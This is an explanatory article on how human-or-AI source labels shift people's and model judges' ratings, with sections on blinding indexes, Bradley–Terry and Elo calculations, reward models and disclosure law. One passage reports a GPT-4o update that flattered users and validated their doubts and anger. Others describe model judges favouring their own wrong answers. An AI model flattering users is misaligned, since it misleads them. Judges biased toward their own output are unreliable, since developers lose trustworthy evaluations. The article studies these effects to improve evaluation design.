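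Participants treated quality as a sign of human authorship, which misled them because they rated the AI poems higher on average (5.30) than the human poems (4.18). They guessed the source correctly only 47.3% of the time. Suppose an undecided reader thinks that 60% of human poems are good but only 30% of AI poems are. After reading a good poem, that reader should be two-thirds sure that a person wrote it. This reasoning is sound, but the assumption that human poems are more often good was wrong for these ten poems.

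Participants recorded each rating before their guess about the author, but they may have formed the guess first. The consent page had told them that the study was about authorship, and after the first poem they knew that they would have to guess.

### Whether the guess changes the rating or the rating changes the guess

*Beauty Is Human* considers four explanations for the link between enjoying a work and believing that a person made it. The belief may increase the enjoyment, or people may take their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker. Another impression, such as a sense that the work has a purpose, may increase both. People may also want their two answers to agree.

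Each explanation has some support. The gap was larger among people with the most negative opinion of AI art (24.8 points) than among those with the most positive (16.6), as we would expect if suspecting an AI spoils some people's enjoyment. But the gap among enthusiasts was still substantial, so dislike of AI cannot be the only cause. Some people also cited quality as their evidence. When their written reasons mentioned something like beauty, emotion or meaning, the verdict was "human" 80% of the time, compared with 22% when they used words such as "generic" or "soulless". Both kinds of reason were rare, making up 1.7% and 2.8% of all written reasons respectively.

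Reversing the order of the questions has not settled the matter. In an earlier experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues, 65 people rated images and judged whether a computer had made them, with the two questions in random order. The order made no difference, but we would also expect that if people were only keeping their answers consistent.

If guesses about authorship affected ratings and nothing else linked the two, the gap between texts people believe are human and texts they believe are AI should be no larger than the effect of a label, because a guess is usually less certain than a label. In the poetry experiment, participants rated poems they believed were human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were AI. Among other participants, who were told that a named poet or an AI had written the poems, the gap was 0.81 points. These gaps are statistically indistinguishable, but the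 poets' fame may have increased the label effect, so some of the 0.89 points probably came from something other than the guess.

Evidence from clinicians points more strongly in that direction. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 licensed Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists to rate replies to letters in a newspaper advice column. The newspaper's expert and a chatbot based on GPT-4 had each answered every letter. The researchers had removed signs of AI writing such as bullet points, and the clinicians guessed the source correctly only 45% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The table shows the differences in points on a five-point scale.

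| Quality rated | Lead of advice believed to be an expert's | Lead of advice the AI really wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Emotional empathy | 1.70 | 0.40 |
| Cognitive empathy | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| Motivational empathy | 1.30 | 0.39 |

The AI's lead was statistically significant only for emotional and motivational empathy, while all four gaps between replies believed to come from different sources were significant. About 94% of the time, the clinicians also preferred the reply they believed came from an expert.

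In the experiments on advice and empathy that used five-point scales, labels changed ratings by 0.13 to 0.45 points. The clinicians' gap of 1.70 points is nearly four times the largest of these. Clinicians may care more about authorship than lay raters do, but it seems likelier that many of them found a reply empathetic and concluded that an expert had written it. The study of clinicians was small, with 104 pairs of replies to six letters, and it recruited fewer than the planned 64 participants.

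### Preferring answers that look machine-written

People can also think that an AI wrote an answer and still prefer it. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, paired AI answers with real users' answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. In each pair, 100 university students chose the answer that looked more like a real user's and the one they would be more likely to like or endorse. The majority thought the AI answer looked less human in 93.3% of the 134 pairs but preferred it in 60.4%.

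At first this seems to conflict with the finding that people credit their favorites to human makers. However, the researchers also reported how often the majority gave different verdicts on the two questions, which lets us work out how the verdicts were related. If the AI answer looked more human in $h$ pairs, won the preference vote in $p$ pairs, and the two verdicts differed in $r$ pairs, it won both votes in $(h+p-r)/2$ pairs. For the 134 pairs above, that is $(9+81-76)/2 = 7$. The table shows the same calculation for two other sets of AI answers, one written after the model saw a real answer as an example and one that a program rewrote to remove excessive explanation.

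| AI answers | Preferred when they looked more human | Preferred when they looked less human |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 7 of 9 (78%) | 74 of 125 (59%) |
| Written with an example | 29 of 34 (85%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |
| Rewritten to explain less | 36 of 41 (88%) | 53 of 91 (58%) |

In all three sets, students preferred the AI answer more often when it looked human, which agrees with *Beauty Is Human*. But they also preferred it in most of the pairs where it looked less human.

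Both questions appeared on the same page, so some students may have based their preference on which answer they had just judged to be human. Others may have deliberately answered the two questions differently because the instructions told them to treat the questions as separate. Asking which answer looked human also hinted that one of them was not, so the students were not blind in the usual sense.

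In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking about AI last. They recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches. Each participant read two posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Every post came with two popular comments from the forum and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5, all without names. Participants rated and ranked the replies before marking the ones they thought an AI had written.

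Participants wrongly marked about one in five human comments as AI-written. They marked the models' replies far more often, and GPT-4o's more often than GPT-5's, but still rated both models' replies as more effective, clearer and more supportive than the human comments. The question about authorship came last, so it could not have primed these ratings. However, the study cannot show how much larger the models' lead would have been if participants had believed that people wrote every reply.

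### Testing whether the blinding worked

Readers' ability to spot AI writing varies a great deal. *Confidence without consensus?* describes studies of medical and academic texts in which blinded readers did anywhere from near chance to moderately well. Researchers therefore need to test the blinding in their own study, and clinical trials offer a method. Patients who might have received either a treatment or a placebo guess which one they got, and Bang's blinding index summarizes their guesses:

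$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{everyone asked}}$$

Researchers calculate the blinding index separately for each actual source. Suppose 100 raters read a model's answer, and 60 say that an AI wrote it, 20 say a person did and 20 do not know. The index is $(60-20)/100 = 0.4$. We would expect these answers if 40 raters could tell the source, 20 had no opinion and the other 40 guessed at random.

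An index of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, −1 means everyone guessed wrongly, and 0 means there were as many correct guesses as wrong ones. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* treats values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing, so 0.4 would count as a failure of blinding.

The index counts "don't know" answers only in the total, because some statisticians suspect that people give them out of caution even when they have an opinion. The number of these answers also depends on how researchers ask. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) found in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* that 29% of patients at one site of a heart trial answered "don't know", compared with 72% at another. They recommend making everyone choose.

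Bang's index can also mislead when raters favour one guess. Suppose another 100 raters read a human's answer, and 50 say AI, 30 say human and 20 do not know. The index for this answer is −0.2. Both groups of raters mostly guess AI, and they are only slightly better than chance at telling the two answers apart. Petroff and colleagues suggest splitting the "don't know" responses equally between AI and human, then subtracting the share who guess AI for the human's answer from the share who guess AI for the model's. Here that is 70% minus 60%, or 0.1. This difference always equals the average of the two Bang indexes.

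The table applies both methods to the guesses in *Beauty Is Human*.

| Works | Bang's index, AI works | Bang's index, human works | Difference in suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Poems | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

People could tell the human and AI pictures apart to some extent. With the poems, they tended to guess "human" for both kinds, and they guessed "AI" slightly more often when a person had written the poem.

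Overall accuracy can hide raters' tendency to favor one answer. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, physicians guessed whether hospital notes came from a person or a model and were right 51.7% of the time. They were right about 35.0% of the notes from one source and 68.3% of those from the other, for Bang indexes of −0.30 and 0.37. The indexes are far from zero largely because the physicians gave the same answer for about two-thirds of the notes from each source. The difference in suspicion, which is the gap between the two sources in how often they gave that answer, was only 0.03.

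In a comparison of two answers, the difference in how often raters suspect an AI matters most. If suspecting an AI lowers a rating by 0.3 points, and raters suspect an AI 10 percentage points more often with one answer than with the other, the comparison is off by only 0.03 points. The same applies when developers compare two models, even though an AI wrote every answer. If 60% of raters suspect an AI when reading one model's answers and 30% when reading the other's, the first model's average rating drops 0.09 points relative to the second's because of its style.

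#### When to ask

Raters should guess the source after they have given all their ratings, because asking earlier draws their attention to authorship. But a late guess may partly reflect how much the rater liked the text. Petroff and colleagues advise asking patients to guess their treatment soon after they receive it, before they can feel its effects. Raters have no such interval, because they form an opinion of a text as they read it.

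Asking raters to guess who wrote a text can affect their ratings. To avoid this, a separate group can read the texts and only guess. Researchers can also randomly assign some raters to guess before rating and the rest to guess afterward. If the ratings differed between the two orders, the question would have affected them. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* describes a similar design, in which researchers randomly assigned patients to guess their treatment early or late.

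Raters can also explain their guesses, as patients did in a trial of laser therapy for nerve pain. A rater who mentions the headings has noticed a stylistic cue, while one who says the answer was more helpful has probably inferred the author from its quality.

#### Why a good guess rate does not prove bias

When a treatment works, patients often correctly guess that they received it. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* therefore warns against taking correct guesses during or after a trial as clear evidence of bias. Similarly, raters may both recognize an AI's answer and rate it higher because it is more thorough. Raters can also recognize a source without holding it against the answer, as Kumar and colleagues' participants may have done.

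Beliefs about the source may affect ratings even when raters guess poorly. The clinicians guessed at about chance, but their ratings were closely tied to what they believed. When guesses are unrelated to the actual source, any effect of belief should raise and lower scores about equally for both kinds of text, making the ratings noisier without consistently favoring either source. In *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, Bang (2016) simulated clinical trials and found the least bias when patients guessed at random or tended to believe they had received the treatment. She also found some evidence that imperfect or partial blinding can be better than none.

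### Disguising the author by rewriting

Model judges may also recognize authors, including themselves, by their style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to prevent this by changing the wording. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a reason for each answer. Each judge then chose between its own answer and another model's. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, judges that recognized their own answer were much more likely to choose it ($r = 0.63$).

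When the researchers had another model replace two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge became more likely to choose the correct answer over its own wrong one. Mistral Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5% and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. Their ability to identify their own answers fell by only about one percentage point, so reduced recognition may not explain the whole improvement. But the edits affected judges more when the edited answer was their own than when they compared two other models' answers, which suggests that recognition played some part.

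In a more thorough disguise, each judge rewrote the other model's answer in its own words so that both answers had the same style. The judges then became better at recognizing their own answers and chose their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the style is the same, a judge goes by which answer it agrees with. Rewriting cannot hide this agreement without changing what the answer says.

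Some judges may have little self-preference to remove. Roytburg and colleagues applied their test to three of the models in this experiment. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B chose their own wrong answers 6.5 and 7.6 points less often than other models' wrong answers, while Llama 4 Scout chose its own 6.5 points more often. This broadly fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that harmful self-preference appeared mainly in larger models.

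When the researchers included cases in which the judge's own answer was correct, the two-word edits made six of nine judges more accurate overall. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most (5.35 points), but DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest judges, lost 2.8 points. The method also requires knowing which answer is the judge's own, because the researchers edited only that answer and did not test editing both.

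Small edits seem to preserve quality. Thirty people compared 500 answers before and after the synonym changes and found no difference. Restyling code was riskier, since about 2% of the rewritten programs no longer gave the same output. The researchers could find and discard these programs by running tests, but most prose can't be tested this way.

Heavier rewriting changes more of the content. Zhang and colleagues' program raised the share of AI answers that looked more human than the real one from 6.7% to 31.1%. But when three model judges checked 200 of the rewritten answers, they found on average that 7.3% contained unsupported additions and only 89.2% remained factually consistent with the original. Kumar and colleagues asked a language model to improve popular Reddit comments with minimal edits, but the average length grew from 113 words to 317. In a second experiment with 49 raters,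 these longer comments ranked highest for overall quality, ahead of the edited versions of GPT-4o's replies, and raters marked them as AI-written less often. Because the model had added so much, their ranking is weak evidence of the original comments' quality.

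## When to hide the source and when to show it

Ratings given without a source label measure how good people think a text is, while ratings given with a true label measure how people will receive it once they know who wrote it. A developer choosing between two versions of a medical chatbot needs unlabeled ratings to find the one with better answers. A hospital deciding whether to offer the chatbot under the notice "This answer was written by AI" needs ratings collected with that notice showing. If people rate the chatbot's answers above those of the hospital's doctors without labels but below them with true labels, both results can be correct.

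Blind ratings are usually the better choice for training a language model. If raters take points off because of an AI label, the model can respond only by changing how it writes, so training on their ratings rewards it for sounding less like an AI, which doesn't make its answers more useful.

The main exception to hiding the source is text that is only good if a person wrote it. A blind rater may be comforted by "I went through the same thing after my divorce", while a user who knows that a chatbot wrote the sentence will see that it is false. Training on blind ratings would teach a chatbot to make such claims. Developers can avoid this by telling raters that AI systems wrote all the answers, without saying which system wrote which. Raters then know what users will know, and no answer gets an advantage from its label.

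### How developers collect preferences now

Arena works much like this. Visitors know that both answers come from language models but not which ones. In a separate mode, visitors pick the models by name, and Arena keeps those votes for research. Companies can also test unreleased models under anonymous labels, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. If the company later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

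A model can still reveal its identity by stating its name. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study critical of Arena, notes that the site discards votes when this happens. The researchers asked each model "Who are you?" so that this rule would keep their test votes out of the ranking, and they used the replies to identify 64 private models from 10 providers.

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site run by the French government. It collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, mostly on conversations in French. Visitors see two unlabeled answers side by side, can continue the conversation, and then vote or react to individual messages. The site then shows the models' names and an estimate of the energy used. On both sites, regular visitors may gradually learn from these reveals how each model writes, which would make their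 ratings less blind.

In OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from the relevant occupation rank unlabeled reports, spreadsheets, slides and other work by models and by other professionals. Each comparison took over an hour. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content alone. They acknowledge that experts may have recognized some models, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Discarding comparisons in which a model named itself, as Arena does, would have removed the most obvious of these clues.

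Model judges also get blinded comparisons. *WorkFactory* (2026) prints the prompt for a model-graded version of the same test, which tells the judge never to infer a model's identity from style, filenames or metadata. A judge could follow this instruction in its written explanation and still be influenced by style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight model judges ranked eight models' answers to the same 200 medical questions, with the names hidden and with them shown. Judges favored their own model by 1.240 on the study's measure of self-preference when the names were hidden, and showing the names reduced this by only 0.094, or about 8%. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce the bias, which the study attributes to features such as style, formatting and ways of reasoning.

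People who rate answers inside a chat product know which system wrote them, and their ratings are sometimes used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company thinks that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The label probably had little to do with the model's behavior.

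Outsiders can rarely check what raters saw. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### A choice model with a label term

The Bradley–Terry model can be extended to include labels. If we write each model's strength as $s_i = e^{q_i}$, the chance that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ is $\sigma(q_i - q_j)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. Here $q_i$ is the quality that raters see in the text. Adding a term $\lambda_i$ for the advantage that its label gives answer $i$, we get

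$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(q_i - q_j + \lambda_i - \lambda_j)$$

In a blind comparison, both $\lambda$ terms are zero, apart from the effect of raters' guesses. Arena already adds features to its version of the model to control for style, and a label term would work the same way.

When both answers have the same label, $\lambda_i$ equals $\lambda_j$ and the two cancel, so a uniform penalty on AI text does not affect comparisons between AI answers.

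The effects of different labels do not cancel. If two models write equally well but one has a famous name that adds 0.2 to its strength, that model wins 55% of the votes. When the names are always true, the ranking would give $q_i + \lambda_i$ as the model's strength. More votes would make that sum more precise but could not separate the model's quality from its fame, because the famous name appears on all of its answers and on no other model's. The same problem arises when raters compare labeled human answers with labeled AI answers.

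Giving both answers the same label may still change the result if the label affects how closely people read. We can represent this by multiplying the quality difference by $w$, the weight raters put on the content, so the chance that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ is $\sigma(w(q_i - q_j))$. In the experiment on logical fallacies, the calculated $w$ was about 0.29 with a human label and 0.87 with an AI label. With these weights, a model that wins 73% of blind votes against a weaker one would win 70% if both answers had AI labels and 57% if both had human labels.

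This shrinkage doesn't change the order of the models, but it makes that order harder to establish. The number of votes needed to detect a small difference grows with $1/w^2$, so a developer would need about a third more votes with AI labels and about twelve times as many with human labels.

A label can change which model ranks higher if it makes raters neglect one quality in particular. Suppose model A's greater accuracy is worth 0.6 to raters and model B's better prose is worth 0.4, so A leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of the votes. If putting the same label on both models' answers halves the weight raters give to accuracy, A's accuracy advantage falls to 0.3, B leads by 0.1, and A wins 47.5% of the votes.

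### The label effect in Elo points

Many leaderboards report strength on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means that a model is ten times as likely to win as to lose. A text chosen with probability $p$ therefore has a lead of

$$D = 400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

We can apply this to Haverals and Martin's experiment, in which people and models chose between GPT-4's texts and Queneau's. With true labels, people chose GPT-4's text 47.8% of the time. The odds are $0.478/0.522 = 0.916$, whose base-10 logarithm is $-0.038$, so GPT-4's text trailed by about 15 points. In the blind condition it led by 37 points, so true labels lowered its rating relative to Queneau's by 52 points. The table gives the same calculation for every condition.

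| Judges and condition | AI text chosen | Odds | Elo lead of AI text | Change from blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, blind | 55.3% | 1.237 | +37 | |
| People, true labels | 47.8% | 0.916 | −15 | −52 |
| People, swapped labels | 61.5% | 1.597 | +81 | +44 |
| Models, blind | 49.4% | 0.976 | −4 | |
| Models, true labels | 29.8% | 0.425 | −149 | −145 |
| Models, swapped labels | 64.1% | 1.786 | +101 | +105 |

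In *WorkFactory*'s listed results for professional tasks, the two highest-rated models are 47 Elo points apart. A label effect as large as the one found in people could hide or double a difference of that size.

The effect could also change the results of *GDPval*, in which experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as or better than a professional's. If we count ties as wins, a loss of 52 points would reduce that figure to about 40%, even though the work would be the same. The true drop would probably be smaller, because an expert who spends an hour on a comparison needs a label less than someone who spends 90 seconds on a short text.

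If all the choices were independent, sampling error would give each change in the table a margin of about 30 points either way. The choice model predicts that the gains under swapped labels should match the losses under true labels, and sampling error may explain why they differ slightly. Pooling thirty exercises also probably makes the effect look smaller than it is for a typical pair, because when nearly everyone prefers the same text, a label changes few votes even if it shifts the odds as much as elsewhere.

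These numbers apply only when one text has a human label and the other an AI label, so they are little help in judging rankings in which every contestant is a model. Arena's own data could help to show how much people respond to the names of particular models, if the site compared votes on the same two models with the names visible and hidden. However, visitors who use the named mode choose the models themselves, so they may differ from other visitors and ask different things. Assigning visitors to the two modes at random would fix this.

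### How a label could reach a reward model that never sees it

Developers might show labels to raters and then delete them before training a reward model, but this would not necessarily remove the labels' influence. The reward model is trained to predict the raters' choices from the texts alone. If AI text has recognizable features, the model can learn to raise or lower scores for those features, reproducing the labels' effect.

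Suppose that raters compare human and AI answers under true labels, and that a human label is worth 0.28 more than an AI label, about the size of the effect in Haverals and Martin's human raters. Suppose also that 80% of the AI answers and 20% of the human ones use bullet points, and that the raters don't care about bullet points. If half of the answers come from each source, an answer with bullet points has an 80% chance of being AI-written and an answer without them has a 20% chance. The reward model will learn roughly

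$$r(y) \approx q(y) + E[\lambda \mid y]$$

where $r(y)$ is its score for text $y$ and $E[\lambda \mid y]$ is the average label advantage of texts that look like $y$. It will therefore score bullet points about $0.6 \times 0.28 = 0.17$ lower, or 29 Elo points. A language model trained to please it would stop using bullet points, although no rater objected to them.

If the researchers had assigned the labels at random, texts with and without bullet points would have had AI labels equally often. The labels would then have added noise to the choices without penalizing any style.

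*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model to work out what happens when stress changes raters' choices. If the effects are independent and cancel out on average, collecting more choices reduces their influence. If stress pushes choices in a consistent direction, averaging doesn't remove the shift. It can enter the reward model, and training a language model on that model's scores can then amplify it. The same reasoning applies to labels, but the paper presents its account of stress as a hypothesis to test.

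Reward models respond to signs of who wrote a text. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found that they consistently rewarded or penalized answers that resembled the writing of particular language models. The researchers could reduce biases about length and expressions of uncertainty by removing one direction from a reward model's internal representation of the text, but they class the bias about models' styles among those that resist this simple correction. A developer might therefore struggle to remove a label's influence afterward.

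Preference data seems to influence which styles a reward model favors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favored text from the language model they were built on. Reward models trained on preference data made for the Tulu models also favored Tulu's answers more than those trained on a different dataset did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' biases with imbalances in their training data and warns that a model may turn a modest imbalance into a stronger preference.

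Reward models can also learn the habits of the people who rated the answers. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a program to write scoring guides that reproduced the choices of two OpenAI reward models. The guide for the model trained on choices by people similar to ChatGPT users gave a lot of weight to concrete, usable content, even if it had minor inaccuracies. The guide for the model trained on experts' choices gave more weight to accuracy and following instructions. Part of the difference arose because the two groups saw different prompts and answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes a reward model as compressing many influences, including the interface raters used and the way the comparison was framed, into one number.

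None of these studies collected choices under source labels, so the full chain from labels to raters' choices to a reward model is plausible but has not been demonstrated in this literature. To test it, researchers could have one group of raters judge a set of human and AI answers blind and another group judge the same answers with true labels. They would train one reward model on each group's choices and have both score new, unlabeled texts. If the label-trained model gave lower scores than the blind-trained model to AI text, or to text resembling it, the labels' effect would have carried over to texts without labels. A third reward model, trained on choices under random labels, should not show this penalty.

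### When a source is good evidence

A rater who cannot check an answer may be right to consider who wrote it. Suppose that two answers give different doses of a drug, that exactly one is correct, and that the rater can't tell which by reading them. Source A gets 90% of such questions right and source B gets 60%. If they make mistakes independently, the odds that A is the one who is right are

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.6} = 6$$

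or 86%. A rater who knows the sources and their records can choose correctly 86% of the time, while a blind rater can only guess.

This fits the choice model exactly. If we set each source's $\lambda$ to its log odds of being right, then $\lambda_A - \lambda_B = \ln 9 - \ln 1.5 = 1.79$, and $\sigma(1.79) = 0.86$. A label term is therefore a bias only to the extent that it is larger or smaller than the source's record justifies.

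The record should matter less once the rater has better evidence. Suppose the rater looks up the dose in a reference that identifies the right answer 95% of the time, and the reference supports source B. The odds for A fall to $6 \times 0.05/0.95 = 0.32$, so A has a 24% chance of being right. A rater who still chooses A is relying too much on the name.

By this standard, laypeople rating health answers have some reason to use a source label. People rating arguments for logical fallacies have much less, because the flaw is in the text. The human label still had a large effect on how people rated fallacious arguments. The label "human" or "AI" alone is also weak evidence, since each covers sources with very different records. A more specific label, such as "cardiologist" or a model's name and version, gives a rater much more information.

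A developer may want to hide the source even when raters would use it sensibly. If the developer already knows that A is right 90% of the time, votes based on that record add no information about the new answers. Such votes can also keep a highly ranked model at the top, because its rank builds a reputation that wins it more votes. A better new model would then struggle to overtake it. Blind votes provide separate evidence, which the developer can combine with the record using known weights.

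### What users want and what the law requires

People generally want to know the source. Participants in a study by Nahar and colleagues ranked the possible sources of a comment and put "no disclosure" last by a wide margin, below even comments by an AI alone. But the participants who saw no labels were the best at telling sound comments from fallacious ones. Readers may want a label for reasons other than accuracy, such as knowing whom to hold responsible. Developers can respect this wish by labeling the finished product, and still hide the source from the raters who help train it.

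Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated output in a form that computers can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. Amendments in 2026 moved some of its deadlines, so developers should check the current text for the date of each duty.

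Blind voting between models is probably compatible with these rules, because visitors to a site such as Arena know they are talking to AI systems, and the site hides only which ones. The same reasoning would not justify telling users of a live chatbot that a person was replying.

The law also affects which comparison is relevant. Gallegos and colleagues point out that most proposals would label AI text and leave human text unlabeled, so comparing AI-labeled text with unlabeled text best predicts a labeling law's effect. In their experiment on policy messages, that difference was negligible. Among participants who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. If AI labels become routine, more people may assume that unlabeled text was written by a human. Unlabeled text would then gain some of the effect of a human label, and blind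 ratings would no longer measure the same thing they do today.

### Collecting both scores

A developer can measure both an answer's quality and its reception by having people rate it blind, then again after learning its source. Arena and the French site already reveal the names after each vote, so they could also ask visitors whether they would now vote differently. In a paid study, raters should finish all their blind ratings before seeing any source, because after the first reveal they will think about authorship when rating later answers.

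When people rate an answer before and after seeing its label, the second rating is less trustworthy than the first. They may stay close to their first score to appear consistent, which would make the label effect look too small, or change it to match what they think the researchers expect, which could make the effect look too large. Comparing their ratings with those of a separate group that sees the labels from the start can show which happened.

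Random assignment avoids these problems. The developer shows true labels to a random share of raters and hides them from the rest. The difference between the two groups' ratings of the same answer is the effect of showing its label. False labels are needed only to find out why a true label changes ratings.

When a study uses both true and swapped labels, averaging the AI text's leads under the two gives a quality score without a blind group. For the people in Haverals and Martin's experiment, leads of −15 and +81 Elo points average 33, close to the blind lead of 37. For the models, the average is −24, compared with a blind lead of −4, so the correction is less accurate where the label effect is very large.

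Smaller effects require more choices to detect. Haverals and Martin's human raters showed a drop from 55.3% to 47.8%, and a study would need about 700 independent choices in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that size. For a drop of two percentage points, it would need nearly 10,000. A large public site could collect that many by showing names to a small share of its visitors, but a typical paid study could not.

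The best condition depends on the decision the ratings are for.

| Purpose of the ratings | What raters should see |
|---|---|
| Training a model to write better answers | No source, or the statement that an AI wrote every answer |
| Ranking models by the quality of their answers | No model names until after the vote |
| Predicting how users will receive a labeled product | The label that users will see |
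| Measuring how much the label matters | True labels for a random share of raters, none for the rest |
| Finding out whether the label hides mistakes | The same random split, with known errors planted in some answers |

Developers should publish the blind and labeled scores separately. A reader who learns that GPT-4's texts led by 37 points blind and trailed by 15 with true labels knows how good people thought the texts were and how much the labels counted against them. The average, a lead of 11 points, describes neither situation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports its two conditions this way and uses the same questions and judges in both, so only the visibility of the names can explain the difference.

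### Whether false labels are acceptable

Researchers who swap labels usually justify the deception by getting participants' consent to the study, having an ethics board approve it, and telling participants the truth afterward. Gallegos and colleagues, for instance, told some participants that a human policy expert had written a message actually written by GPT-4o, and disclosed the real author at the end. Stanford's review board approved that study, and Princeton's approved one by Haverals and Martin that also included swapped labels.

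The risk of a false label depends on what the text is about. Someone who believes that Queneau wrote GPT-4's bus story comes to little harm, but someone who believes that a doctor wrote an AI's advice about a symptom may act on it. Researchers should therefore check such advice beforehand and tell each participant afterward exactly which labels were false. A general statement that some were false would leave the participant unsure about all of them. Generic labels such as "a physician" are also safer than real names, because a false label with a real name attributes words to someone who never wrote them.

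False labels are much harder to justify on a public site or in a chat product. Visitors have not agreed to take part in a deceptive experiment, and many leave before anyone can correct the false information. If a service were caught using false labels, its users would stop believing true ones too, so it could no longer use labels to measure anything. Warning people in advance that some labels may be false is more honest, but it weakens their belief in the labels and so changes the effect being measured. Showing true labels to a random share of visitors avoids both the deception and the need for a warning.

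These objections don't apply to model judges in the same way, because swapping the labels in a judge's prompt deceives no person. Sun and colleagues recommend using such swaps to audit judges, along with blind judging. They also warn that someone could raise the score of poor health advice by falsely labeling it as an expert's. Anyone who publishes data from these audits should record the actual source beside every false label, or later users may train other systems on data that names the wrong authors.
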